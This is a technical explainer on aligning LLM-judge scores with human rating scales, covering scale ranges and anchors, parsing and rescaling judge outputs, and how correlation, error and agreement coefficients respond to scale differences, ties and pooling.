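# Matching LLM judge scores to human rating scales

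## Rating scales, human labels and how an LLM judge produces a score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, such as a chatbot's answer, a news summary or a translation, usually in place of a human annotator. Judges have spread because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Researchers check a judge by running it on texts that people have already rated. The judge's task is then to predict the human annotators' score from the text and a rubric (the written scoring instructions).

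An LLM judge can rank texts much as people do and still give the wrong scores, for instance a 3 wherever people gave a 4. This does little harm when only comparing two systems, but it matters when a company rejects every answer below 3 or prints a judge's average next to a human average. Matching the scores starts with knowing which scale people used, and the common scales differ more than you would expect from their names.

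### Five scales in use

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's dataset of chatbot responses, uses a 0–4 scale. At least three annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset has 21,362 responses with a mean helpfulness score of 2.87, well above the scale's midpoint of 2.

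*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected the output of 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each of coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B) contains sentence pairs, each scored for similarity in meaning from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale and explains that, for that year's English data, five crowdworkers scored each pair and the label is the average of their scores.

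The 1–10 range comes from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chatbots. The judge prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) sets this range for the LLM judge. The people who evaluated MT-Bench answers instead chose between two answers at a time.

Human raters in machine translation have long scored translations from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) used the same range for an LLM judge they named GEMBA. They tested it against a different kind of human label, in which professionals mark the individual errors in a translation. They compared only how GEMBA and people ranked translations and translation systems, so GEMBA's scores did not have to equal human scores.

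| Scale | Score range | Whole-number scores available | Scores with a description | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0–4 | 5 | all five | whole number |
| SummEval | 1–5 | 5 | none; higher is better | average of three experts or five crowd workers |
| STS-B | 0–5 | 6 | all six | average of five people |
| MT-Bench judge | 1–10 | 10 | none | none on this range |
| GEMBA direct assessment | 0–100 | 101 | 0 and 100 | error-based score on another scale |

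### Four things that "the scale" runs together

The word "scale" covers score range, granularity, score descriptions and rating convention, and each can change while the others stay put.

The score range is the lowest and highest scores allowed. Common scale names such as "Likert-5" give the number of levels but not the end points. Wang and colleagues use that term both for their annotators' 0–4 ratings and for the 1–5 scale in a prompt that had a language model rate each request's complexity.

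Granularity is the number of distinct scores that a rater can give within the range. The evaluation prompt in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) has GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25, which allows 37 scores where whole numbers would allow ten. A judge can use far fewer scores than the scale allows. On roughly 107,000 translations, GPT-4 with GEMBA's main prompt produced only 18 of 101 possible values, and 83% of its scores were 90, 95 or 100. Kocmi and Federmann point out that the translations may have been that good. That would explain a high average, but it would hardly explain why GPT-4 almost never gave a 91 or a 97.

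Score descriptions, which many papers call anchors, are the words attached to scores in the rubric. In STS-B, a 4 means that two sentences differ only in unimportant details, and a 3 means that they differ in something important. Judge prompts often describe scores in less detail. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), the judge rates MT-Bench answers from 1 to 5, with only the two ends described, as "Very Bad" and "Very Good". *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reproduces a translation prompt that asks for a score out of 100 without describing any scores. Sometimes the judge gets less guidance than the human raters did. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) gave their judges only the range 0 to 5 for STS-B, without the six descriptions the annotators had.

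A rating convention is how a group of raters uses a scale: how strict they are, how much of the range they use, and what its ends mean to them. No rubric fully determines it. Fabbri and colleagues gave experts and crowd workers the same instructions, but the experts rated one well-written summary 5.0 for coherence on average, and the crowd workers rated it 3.4.

How people use a rating scale also depends on what else they see while rating. HelpSteer2 annotators scored two responses to the same request one after the other, because Wang and colleagues had found in early trials that this helped them place each score. SummEval raters saw summaries in groups of five, always including the article's reference summary. A judge that reads one summary per prompt has no other summary to compare it with. The FusionRoute prompt shows the judge two answers and forbids equal scores, so each score depends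 partly on the other answer.

### Fractional labels and whole-number judges

Human labels and judge scores often differ in granularity even when they share the same range. SummEval's expert labels include 2.7, 3.3 and 4.7 because each label is the average of three whole-number ratings, which is always a multiple of one third. With five raters, the average is a multiple of one fifth. Judges usually output whole numbers, and *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) found that they did so even when the prompt explicitly requested decimals.

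A judge that gives only whole-number scores cannot exactly match a fractional average of expert ratings. If three experts' ratings average 3.67, the closest score the judge can give is 4, which is off by 0.33. If remainders of zero, one third and two thirds were equally common, a judge that always chose the nearest whole number would miss by 0.22 on average. It would also give the same score to many texts whose expert averages differed. Liu and colleagues get fractional scores from the judge by computing an expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each.

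Researchers also define the human label differently. For SummEval, Asato and colleagues keep fractional labels, and in one of their measures they split a label of 3.7 into a 30% share for score 3 and a 70% share for score 4. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) also uses SummEval but defines the human score as a whole number. An error of 0.5 in one study is therefore not necessarily comparable with an error of 0.5 in the other.

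### From a prompt to a recorded score

Most scoring prompts now in use derive from two published in 2023, GEMBA's and G-Eval's, which both end where the most likely continuation is a number. GEMBA's prompt is a single instruction that states the score range and describes its ends, followed by the source text, the translation and the unfinished line "Score:". G-Eval's prompt is laid out as a form. It introduces the task, defines one criterion with its range, and lists evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand. The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a blank field such as "Coherence:".

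The G-Eval and GEMBA prompts have outlasted the models they were written for. Asato and colleagues score SummEval using G-Eval's wording without its evaluation steps. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applies GEMBA's 0–100 prompt to translations from Pali, adding only an instruction to reply with a number alone. One of its judge panels consists of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

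A minimal prompt of this kind for a 0–4 helpfulness rating could read:

```
Rate how helpful the response is to the person who made the request.
Use a whole number from 0 to 4.
0 = of no use
1 = of slight use, mostly misses the request
2 = meets part of the request
3 = meets the request, with small gaps
4 = meets the request fully

Request: {request}
Response: {response}

Reply with the number only.
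Helpfulness (0-4):
```

A program fills in the two slots and sends the prompt to the model. The model computes a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one, say "3". So far this is text. A second piece of code, the parser, has to find a number in the reply, convert it and check that it lies between 0 and 4. The result is the raw score. The simplest parser takes the first number it finds, which is how Kocmi and Federmann handled replies that gave a score and went on to explain it. The rule works for most replies and fails on some:

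| Reply | First number found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | correct |
| 3/4 | 3 | correct |
| On a scale of 0 to 4, this is a 3 | 0 | valid-looking but wrong |
| Three | none | unparseable |
| 8 | 8 | out of range |

The third row is the most dangerous case because nothing flags the mistake. MT-Bench's prompt guards against it by having the judge explain first and then put its rating in double square brackets, so the parser can ignore every other number. Judges also sometimes write words in place of digits. When Kocmi and Federmann had models rate translations with one to five stars, the models gave two-star ratings as a digit, a word or two asterisks, and sometimes in the target language.

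Clipping is one of three common treatments for a reply with no usable score. It moves an out-of-range number to the nearest end of the scale, so on a 0 to 4 scale, x becomes min(max(x, 0), 4). This is harmless for a 4.2 left over from some calculation, but for a reply of 8 it is a guess, and probably a bad one. Clipping records the 8 as a 4, the top score, even though the model may have used a ten-point scale, on which 8 is not the top score.

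Re-sampling handles an invalid reply by sending the prompt again. Kocmi and Federmann raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of token more random, until a reply fell within the range. They seldom had to do this with capable models. Davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, gave no invalid replies to the main prompt across 106,758 translations. The weaker Curie model gave invalid replies for about 8% of the translations with that prompt and 89% with another.

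The third treatment is to drop the item. In their main experiments, Subasic and colleagues dropped the replies they could not parse, which made up 2% or less of the total, but one small model, Qwen3.5-2b, had a failure rate of up to 20%. At that rate, the remaining scores may no longer represent the whole dataset, because failures may be more common for good texts than for bad ones, or the reverse. A study that drops or clips replies should report how many.

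### Moving a score to another range

When judge and annotators used different ranges, linear rescaling puts the scores on a common one. To move a score x from the range a–b to the range c–d:

y = c + (x − a) × (d − c) / (b − a)

The fraction is the ratio of the two scales' widths, and the subtraction and addition align their lower ends. The 0–4 and 1–5 scales have equal widths, so the formula for converting from the first to the second reduces to y = x + 1. Subasic and colleagues apply this offset to HelpSteer2 to match the scale of their other datasets.

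The linear conversion from a 1–10 scale to a 0–4 scale is y = 4(x − 1)/9. A 1 becomes 0, a 7 becomes 2.67, and a 10 becomes 4. If the results are rounded to whole numbers, 1 and 2 become 0, 3 and 4 become 1, and so on up to 9 and 10, which become 4. Multiplying by 0.4 instead is wrong because it turns the lowest score into 0.4 rather than 0.

People often make the same mistake when they convert scores to fractions. Dividing a 1–5 score by 5 gives values from 0.2 to 1, with the middle score of 3 at 0.6. The correct way to convert a score x to the 0–1 range is (x − 1)/4, which puts 3 at 0.5. Dividing by the maximum works only for scales that start at 0.

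The ranges 0–5 and 1–5 are easy to confuse, but 0–5 has six whole-number scores and 1–5 has five. Converting 1–5 scores linearly to 0–5 gives 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, so the three middle scores are no longer whole numbers. The midpoint is 3 on the 1–5 scale and 2.5 on the 0–5 scale, so a rater limited to whole numbers can choose the exact midpoint only on 1–5.

### Why correct arithmetic leaves rating convention untouched

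Linear rescaling maps the ends of one range to the ends of the other and spaces the scores between them evenly. It therefore assumes that both groups of raters mean the same thing by the ends and by each step. If they don't, the converted scores can differ from human ratings even though the arithmetic is correct. For example, moving GPT-4's GEMBA scores from 0–100 to 1–5 turns a 90 into 4.6 and a 95 into 4.8, and about 84% of all its scores round to 5. These would match human ratings only if people had also given a 5 to about 84% of the translations.

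When the ranges already match, the formula reduces to y = x and leaves the scores unchanged. Asato and colleagues ran five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, using the dataset's own 0–4 range. Four of the models gave most responses a 3, while the most common human label was 4. The researchers attributed this to the models' limited ability. The prompt may also have contributed, because it reserved 4 for a response that "perfectly and comprehensively" addresses the request, whereas the annotators' guidelines described complete alignment with the spirit of the request. The experiment did not vary the wording, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

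Adding 1 to every score would turn those 3s into the 4s that people gave, but it would also push the judge's 4s out of the range and raise scores that had been right. Fitting a better correction requires texts with both a human and a judge score, and even a fitted correction may not reproduce the human ratings. SummEval's experts rated two flawed summaries 2.0 and 5.0 for consistency, while crowd workers rated the same two 3.4 and 3.2. The two groups disagree about which summary is more faithful to its article, so no correction that preserves the order of the scores can turn one set of ratings into the other.

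## What each agreement measure registers when two scales differ

Some agreement measures ignore a difference in scale between a judge and human raters, while others count it as disagreement.

Take two invented judges, each scoring five texts to which people gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
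| Judge B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Judge A ranks the texts correctly but never goes below 3. The affine map 2x − 5 turns its scores into exactly the human ones. An affine map is a correction of the form a + b × score, which shifts and stretches the scale. Judge B has the same average and spread as the human raters, but it swaps texts 1 and 2 and also texts 4 and 5. No increasing map can undo the first swap, because it would have to turn 2 into 1 and 1 into 2. The best compromise gives texts 1 and 2 the same score, such as 1.5, and does likewise for texts 4 and 5, which leaves an average error of 0.4.

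In the formulas below, h and j are a text's human and judge scores, n is the number of texts, m is a mean, and s is a standard deviation. The covariance, cov(h, j), is the average product of the two scores' differences from their own means.

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

r = cov(h, j) / (s_h × s_j)

Pearson's r subtracts the means, which cancels any shift, and divides by the standard deviations, which cancels any stretch. Judge A's scores lie exactly on a line, so its r is 1, while Judge B's is 0.8. Pandit and Schuller (2019) point out in *The Many-to-Many Mapping* that r cannot distinguish scores that are equal from scores that lie on another straight line.

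Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r computed on ranks. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Judge B's ranks are off by 1 for four texts, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Any strictly increasing map leaves the ranks alone, even a curved one such as squaring scores from 1 to 5. Squaring would change r.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares how the judge and the human raters order each pair of texts. If they agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then without ties τ = (C − D)/(C + D). Judge B orders 8 of its 10 pairs as the human raters do and reverses 2, so its τ is 0.6. Its Spearman correlation, ρ, is 0.8, so one study's ρ should not be compared with another study's τ.

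Pearson's r is also more sensitive to outliers than Kendall's τ. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one extreme point to noisy invented scores gave an r of 0.99 and a τ of 0.82.

### Error and distribution

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in points:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ|j − h|

The mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.0 for Judge A and 0.8 for Judge B. Half a point matters more on a 0–4 scale than on a 0–100 scale, so researchers often divide MAE by the width of the range. A 1–5 scale has a width of 4, so the two errors become 0.25 and 0.20. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) similarly divides the error on exam questions by the marks available.

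Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared misses, so one miss of 2 points costs as much as four misses of 1 point. It also splits into three parts:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ(j − h)² = (m_j − m_h)² + (s_j − s_h)² + 2 × s_h × s_j × (1 − r)

Mean squared error (MSE) has three parts, which come from a difference in averages, a difference in spread, and imperfect correlation. Judge A's MSE of 1.5 consists of 1.0 from the difference in averages and 0.5 from the difference in spread. Judge B's MSE of 0.8 comes entirely from imperfect correlation. An affine map can remove the first two parts completely, but some error remains whenever the correlation r is below 1.

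The signed bias, m_j − m_h, shows whether a judge scores higher or lower than people on average. It is +1 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. A judge with a bias near zero can still misscore individual texts because, as *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) notes, positive and negative errors cancel. For example, a third judge could give the five texts 2.6, 2.8, 3, 3.2 and 3.4, for a bias of 0 and an MAE of 0.96. This judge shows score compression, meaning that it uses a narrower part of the range than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) checks for compression by comparing the standard deviation of the judge's scores with that of the human scores.

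Exact match is the share of texts on which the judge's score equals the human score. It is 20% for both judges, since A matches the human score only on text 5 and B only on text 3.

Wasserstein distance compares how often each score occurs, not which text received it. When there are equal numbers of human and judge scores, you sort both lists and average the gaps between scores in the same position. Judge A's distance is 1.0. Judge B's is 0 because Judge B gave each score as often as people did, even though four of its five scores went to the wrong text. A low distance is useful evidence about how a judge uses the scale, but randomly shuffled human scores would also produce one.

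### Coefficients of absolute agreement

Four common coefficients reach 1 only when the judge's scores equal the human ones. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) modifies Pearson's formula:

CCC = 2 × cov(h, j) / (s_h² + s_j² + (m_h − m_j)²)

Pandit and Schuller write the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) as Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty factor for differences in average and spread between the two sets of scores. For Judge A, r is 1 and the penalty factor is 0.57, so CCC is 0.57. Judge B's scores have the same average and spread as the human ratings, so its CCC equals its r of 0.8.

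Pandit and Schuller prove that a smaller error does not guarantee a higher CCC. The compressed judge above has an MSE of 1.28, lower than Judge A's 1.5, but its CCC is only 0.38. Its scores stay close to the middle of the scale, which limits its errors, but they barely differ between the worst text and the best.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, the text's quality, the rater's strictness and noise. In the version for absolute agreement, ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the texts:

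ICC = var(texts) / (var(texts) + var(raters) + var(noise))

Researchers estimate it from an analysis of variance. With k raters, and MS for the mean squares of texts, raters and residual error, the formula given by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, is:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_texts − MS_error) / (MS_texts + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k/n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

When comparing one judge with a human average, k is 2. Judge A's absolute-agreement ICC is 0.63 and Judge B's is 0.83. A second version, consistency ICC, leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so a constant difference in strictness doesn't lower it. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC therefore indicates bias, according to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019). Judge A's consistency ICC is 0.80. It is below 1 because A's scores have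 half the spread of the human ones, and consistency ICC ignores only constant differences. If a paper reports "ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether a constant difference in strictness would lower the value.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the most common measure in comparisons of LLM and human essay scores, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). *DSBench* (2024) defines it for a scale with N levels, using two tables and a set of weights. Table O counts the texts that received each combination of human and judge score. Table E gives the counts you would expect if each rater gave each score as often as they actually did, but the two sets of scores were unrelated. Each cell has a weight, w, equal to the squared difference between its two scores divided by (N − 1)².

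QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The (N − 1)² cancels, so the fraction is the observed MSE divided by the MSE expected by chance. The chance value is s_h² + s_j² + (m_h − m_j)², so QWK equals CCC when both use the same numerical scores. Judge A gets 0.57 and Judge B gets 0.8, as before. The formula needs a fixed list of levels, so A's half points must count as separate levels, and rounding them first would change the result.

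Unweighted kappa, or Cohen's kappa, counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. It equals (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the exact-match rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

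α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between all scores pooled across texts. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing scores. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences in points, Judge A gets 0.55 and Judge B gets 0.82. With ordinal alpha, which measures how far apart two scores are in the combined ranking of all human and judge scores, Judge A gets 0.71. Judge A scores below 1 even on the ordinal measure because changing only the judge's scores changes where they fall among the human ones.

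Ordinal alpha gives partial credit for adjacent scores. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 55.8% of items, and ordinal alpha was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, which also handles several raters but treats scores as unordered categories, was lower because many of the disagreements were between 1 and 2.

Any of these coefficients can mislead when one side of a comparison is an average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes how earlier studies compared alpha among individual raters with alpha between the judge and a pooled human label. Pooling smooths out individual quirks, so the judge was compared with a steadier target than the raters were. The paper's fairer baseline compares each human rater with the pooled rating of the others. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under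 Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge correlated better with the average of 16 experts than the experts did with one another, but averaging alone would be expected to produce some of that advantage.

### Which measures survive a change of scale

The table shows both judges' results. Its last two columns concern maps applied only to the judge's scores. The affine maps here have a positive slope, since a negative slope would reverse the ranking.

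| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Survives an affine map | Survives any strictly increasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| MAE | 1.00 | 0.80 | no | no |
| MAE divided by range | 0.25 | 0.20 | no | no |
| MSE | 1.50 | 0.80 | no | no |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.63 | 0.83 | no | no |
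| CCC | 0.57 | 0.80 | no | no |
| QWK | 0.57 | 0.80 | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.55 | 0.82 | no | no |
| Exact match | 20% | 20% | no | no |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 0.00 | no | no |

Judge A does better on all three correlations, while Judge B does better or ties on every other measure. Converting each Judge A score x to 2x − 5 makes Judge A perfect on all twelve.

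A fitted affine map cannot improve a judge's Pearson correlation with human ratings. If a study reports a higher r after such a correction, either something else changed, such as the set of texts, or the researchers rounded or clipped the corrected scores. Rounding and clipping can merge different scores, so they are not strictly increasing and can change even rank correlations.

Converting both the human and judge scores from 0–4 to 0–100 with the same linear formula doesn't change the correlations, CCC, ICC or MAE divided by range. It does make plain MAE 25 times larger and MSE 625 times larger.

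### Ties and the number of levels

A tie occurs when two texts get the same score. If a rater used every level equally often, about 20% of pairs would tie on a five-level 0–4 scale and about 1% on a scale with 101 levels. In practice people and judges favour some scores, which produces more ties. Deutsch and colleagues studied English–German translations that professionals had scored by marking errors. Among translations of the same sentence, 53% of pairs had equal human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. The GEMBA prompt with GPT-4 tied 70% of pairs, while COMET-22, a trained metric that outputs decimals, tied 1.3%.

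Versions of Kendall's τ differ in how they handle ties. Let T_h be the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, T_j the number tied only in the judge's scores, and T_hj the number tied in both.

τ_a = (C − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_j + T_hj)

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h) × (C + D + T_j)]

Tau-a counts every pair in the denominator, so any tie keeps it below 1, even when the judge copies the human scores exactly. Tau-b leaves out pairs tied in both sets of scores, so it can reach 1 when the judge and the humans tie the same pairs. Neither measure adds to its numerator when the judge correctly ties a pair.

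The measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose, pairwise accuracy, does give that credit. It is the share of all pairs that the judge either orders correctly or correctly ties:

accuracy = (C + T_hj) / (C + D + T_h + T_j + T_hj)

In their example, six texts have human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first gets 14 of 15 pairs right, reversing only the last two texts. The second gets 6 pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four texts that people scored equally.

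| | Tau-a | Tau-b | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Tau-a prefers the second metric and tau-b sees almost no difference. Pairwise accuracy clearly prefers the first.

A metric with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie, so it rarely earns credit for one under pairwise accuracy. Tie calibration addresses this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. It tries the score differences in the data as thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For GEMBA with GPT-4, the best threshold on the English–German data was 4 points out of 100. An affine map of the scores only rescales the threshold, so the calibrated accuracy stays the same. A curved map can change the accuracy because it alters which score differences are small.

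Some judges' rankings changed a lot with the choice of measure. GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics by tau-b and sixth by calibrated accuracy. One reason is that tau-b is undefined when a metric gives every item in a group the same score, and researchers usually leave such groups out of the average. A metric can therefore raise its average by tying everything on sentences where it would otherwise rank translations poorly. Calibrated accuracy avoids this problem, but its values need to be compared with a baseline. A dummy metric that tied every pair scored 0.534, while GEMBA with GPT-4 scored 0.573 and the best metric scored 0.605.

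The threshold also depends on the dataset. For Chinese–English, the value chosen on one year's data did not carry over to the next, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% to 41%. Their case for rewarding ties assumes human ties are reliable. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, question that assumption for coarse scales such as 1–5, where two texts can both score 4 and still differ noticeably in quality.

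SummEval's fractional labels create the opposite mismatch, because they can take 13 values while a judge that gives whole-number scores can use only 5. Gao and colleagues sampled each judge up to ten times and averaged its scores, which made more values possible. Pearson and Spearman correlations on individual texts rose, while Kendall's barely changed. Averaging also reduces the randomness in a judge's scores, so the extra values may not explain all of the rise.

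The exact-match rate falls as a scale gains levels, even if the judge is no worse. If a human gives 72 out of 100 and the judge gives 74, the scores don't match, but both become 7 when converted to 0–10 and rounded, and both become 3 on 0–4. Random guessing matches about 20% of the time on a five-level scale, and *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) calculates that it matches about 9% of the time on a 0–10 scale. The looser "within one point" measure has the same problem, since two raters choosing at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time on 0–4 but only 26% on 0–10. Neither exact-match nor within-one-point rates are therefore comparable across scales with different numbers of levels.

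### Narrow spread and pooled tasks

Correlation and ICC depend on how much the texts differ in quality, as well as on how accurate the judge is. Suppose human and judge scores each equal a text's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 0.25. If true quality has variance 1, correlation and ICC are both 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the texts are more similar and true quality has variance 0.1, both drop to 0.1/0.35, or 0.29. MAE is 0.56 in both cases because the noise hasn't changed.

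Correlation can be low even when scores are close if most of the texts are good. In the managerial study, the LLM judge and the experts both gave scores near the top of a 1–5 scale on one dimension, which left little variation to rank. Their correlation on that dimension was only moderate, although most of the judge's scores across the whole study were within one point of the expert average. Similarly, Li and colleagues found almost the same MAE divided by the scale's range on SummEval and STS-B, but a much lower ICC on SummEval.

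Kappa gives even odder results when one score dominates. Two raters might each score 100 texts, giving 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, but never giving a 4 to the same text. They agree on 90 texts, and MAE is only 0.1. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative, at −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports this pattern, known as the kappa paradox, in ratings of legal text. The negative value correctly reflects that the raters don't agree on which texts are worse, even though their scores are close.

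Pooling unlike tasks has the opposite effect. In the next example, people score every text in one task 1 or 2 and every text in another task 4 or 5. The judge's scores distinguish the two tasks but agree with the human scores no better than chance within either.

| | Human scores | Judge scores | Pearson's r | ICC | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
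| Task 2 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The pooled coefficients are high only because the tasks have different averages. In a real but less extreme case, Li and colleagues measured how well six LLM judges agreed with one another on a 0–5 scale. ICC was 0.94 when six benchmarks were pooled, but 0.63 on MT-Bench alone and 0.57 on SummEval alone. Pooling can also lower a coefficient, for instance if the judge is strict on one task and lenient on another. The remedy in both cases is to compute each measure separately for each task and show the spread of human scores beside it.

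### Individual texts and whole systems

Item-level agreement compares scores for individual texts. System-level agreement first averages all the scores of each system, such as a chatbot or a summariser, and then compares those averages. The second can be perfect when the first is terrible:

| | Human scores | Judge scores | Human average | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3 | 3 |
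| System Y | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4 | 4 |

Every individual score is off by 2 points, but both averages are exactly right.

Averaging reduces random errors but not a constant bias. If a judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in its average over SummEval's 100 articles has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a judge scores every text half a point too high, every system average will also be half a point too high, but the system ranking will still be correct.

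There are several ways to compute a correlation on individual texts. The simplest puts all the texts into one list. Another compares the systems' outputs for the same input and averages the results over inputs, which suits a judge that picks the best of several answers to one request. A third compares one system's outputs across inputs and averages over systems. The names are easy to mix up because Gao and colleagues call the third method "item level", while Deutsch and colleagues call the second "group-by-item".

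Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient, using 32 automatic metrics on six datasets. On SummEval, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically. To test stability, they repeatedly split the inputs in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and computed Kendall's correlation between the two rankings. This correlation averaged 0.77 for Pearson's r over one list of all texts and 0.49 for Spearman's ρ on system averages. The low figure is unsurprising because each dataset has only 5 to 16 systems, and with so few points one swapped pair can change ρ a lot. Stability alone does not make a measure good, however. A single list mixes differences between systems with differences between inputs, so it can benefit from the same kind of pooling as the two tasks above.

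### What to report for ranking, thresholds and averages

For ranking, the suitable measures are tau-b or pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, reported with the share of ties on each side. They should be computed within each input for choosing among answers, and on system averages for a leaderboard. Ranking doesn't require correcting the judge's scale, provided the same correction would apply to every text. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, makes the same distinction for human raters. Systematic differences in strictness matter little for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but they matter for applying a fixed cut-off or using the average rating.

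When scores are used to accept or reject texts at a threshold, the useful measures are the share of bad texts accepted, the share of good texts rejected, and kappa on the resulting yes-or-no decisions. If a company rejects every text below 3, Judge A wrongly accepts texts 1 and 2, while Judge B makes no mistakes despite its lower correlation. Moving Judge A's cut-off from 3 to 4 fixes both errors. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, computes kappa at the pass mark because a high correlation over the whole scale does not guarantee agreement on who passes.

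When averages will be published, the first measure to report is signed bias, computed separately for each system or task being averaged. A bias that is the same everywhere is easy to subtract, but one that differs between systems distorts comparisons between them. If individual scores will also replace human ones, it is also necessary to report MAE divided by range, the standard deviations of both sets of scores, and either CCC or absolute-agreement ICC. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) combines two kinds of measure, testing correlation first and then kappa. Pearson's r is still worth reporting with the absolute measures because a high r with a low CCC suggests a scale difference that an affine map can remove, while similar low values of both suggest errors that it can't.

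## Which number best predicts a human rating

People often disagree about how good a text is, so a judge that has to give one number must choose among several plausible human ratings. Suppose many annotators rated the same summary from 1 to 5, and 10% gave it a 2, 35% a 3, 25% a 4 and 30% a 5. Even with these exact percentages, a judge would have three reasonable answers. The mean rating is 3.75. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, is 4. The mode, the most common rating, is 3.

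The best of the three depends on how you measure a miss. The table shows what each answer would score on average against one annotator picked at random:

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (mean) | 0.99 | 0.875 | 0% |
| 4 (median) | 1.05 | 0.85 | 25% |
| 3 (mode) | 1.55 | 0.95 | 35% |

The mean minimizes expected squared error because the expected squared error of any prediction x equals the variance of the ratings plus (x − mean)², and the second term is zero only at the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a prediction slightly moves it further from every rating below it and closer to every rating above it, so the total absolute error stops falling once half the ratings lie on each side. The mode gives the most exact matches because it is the most common rating. If a prediction only had to be within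 one point of the rating, the best whole number would be 4, which is close enough for 90% of these annotators, compared with 70% for 3.

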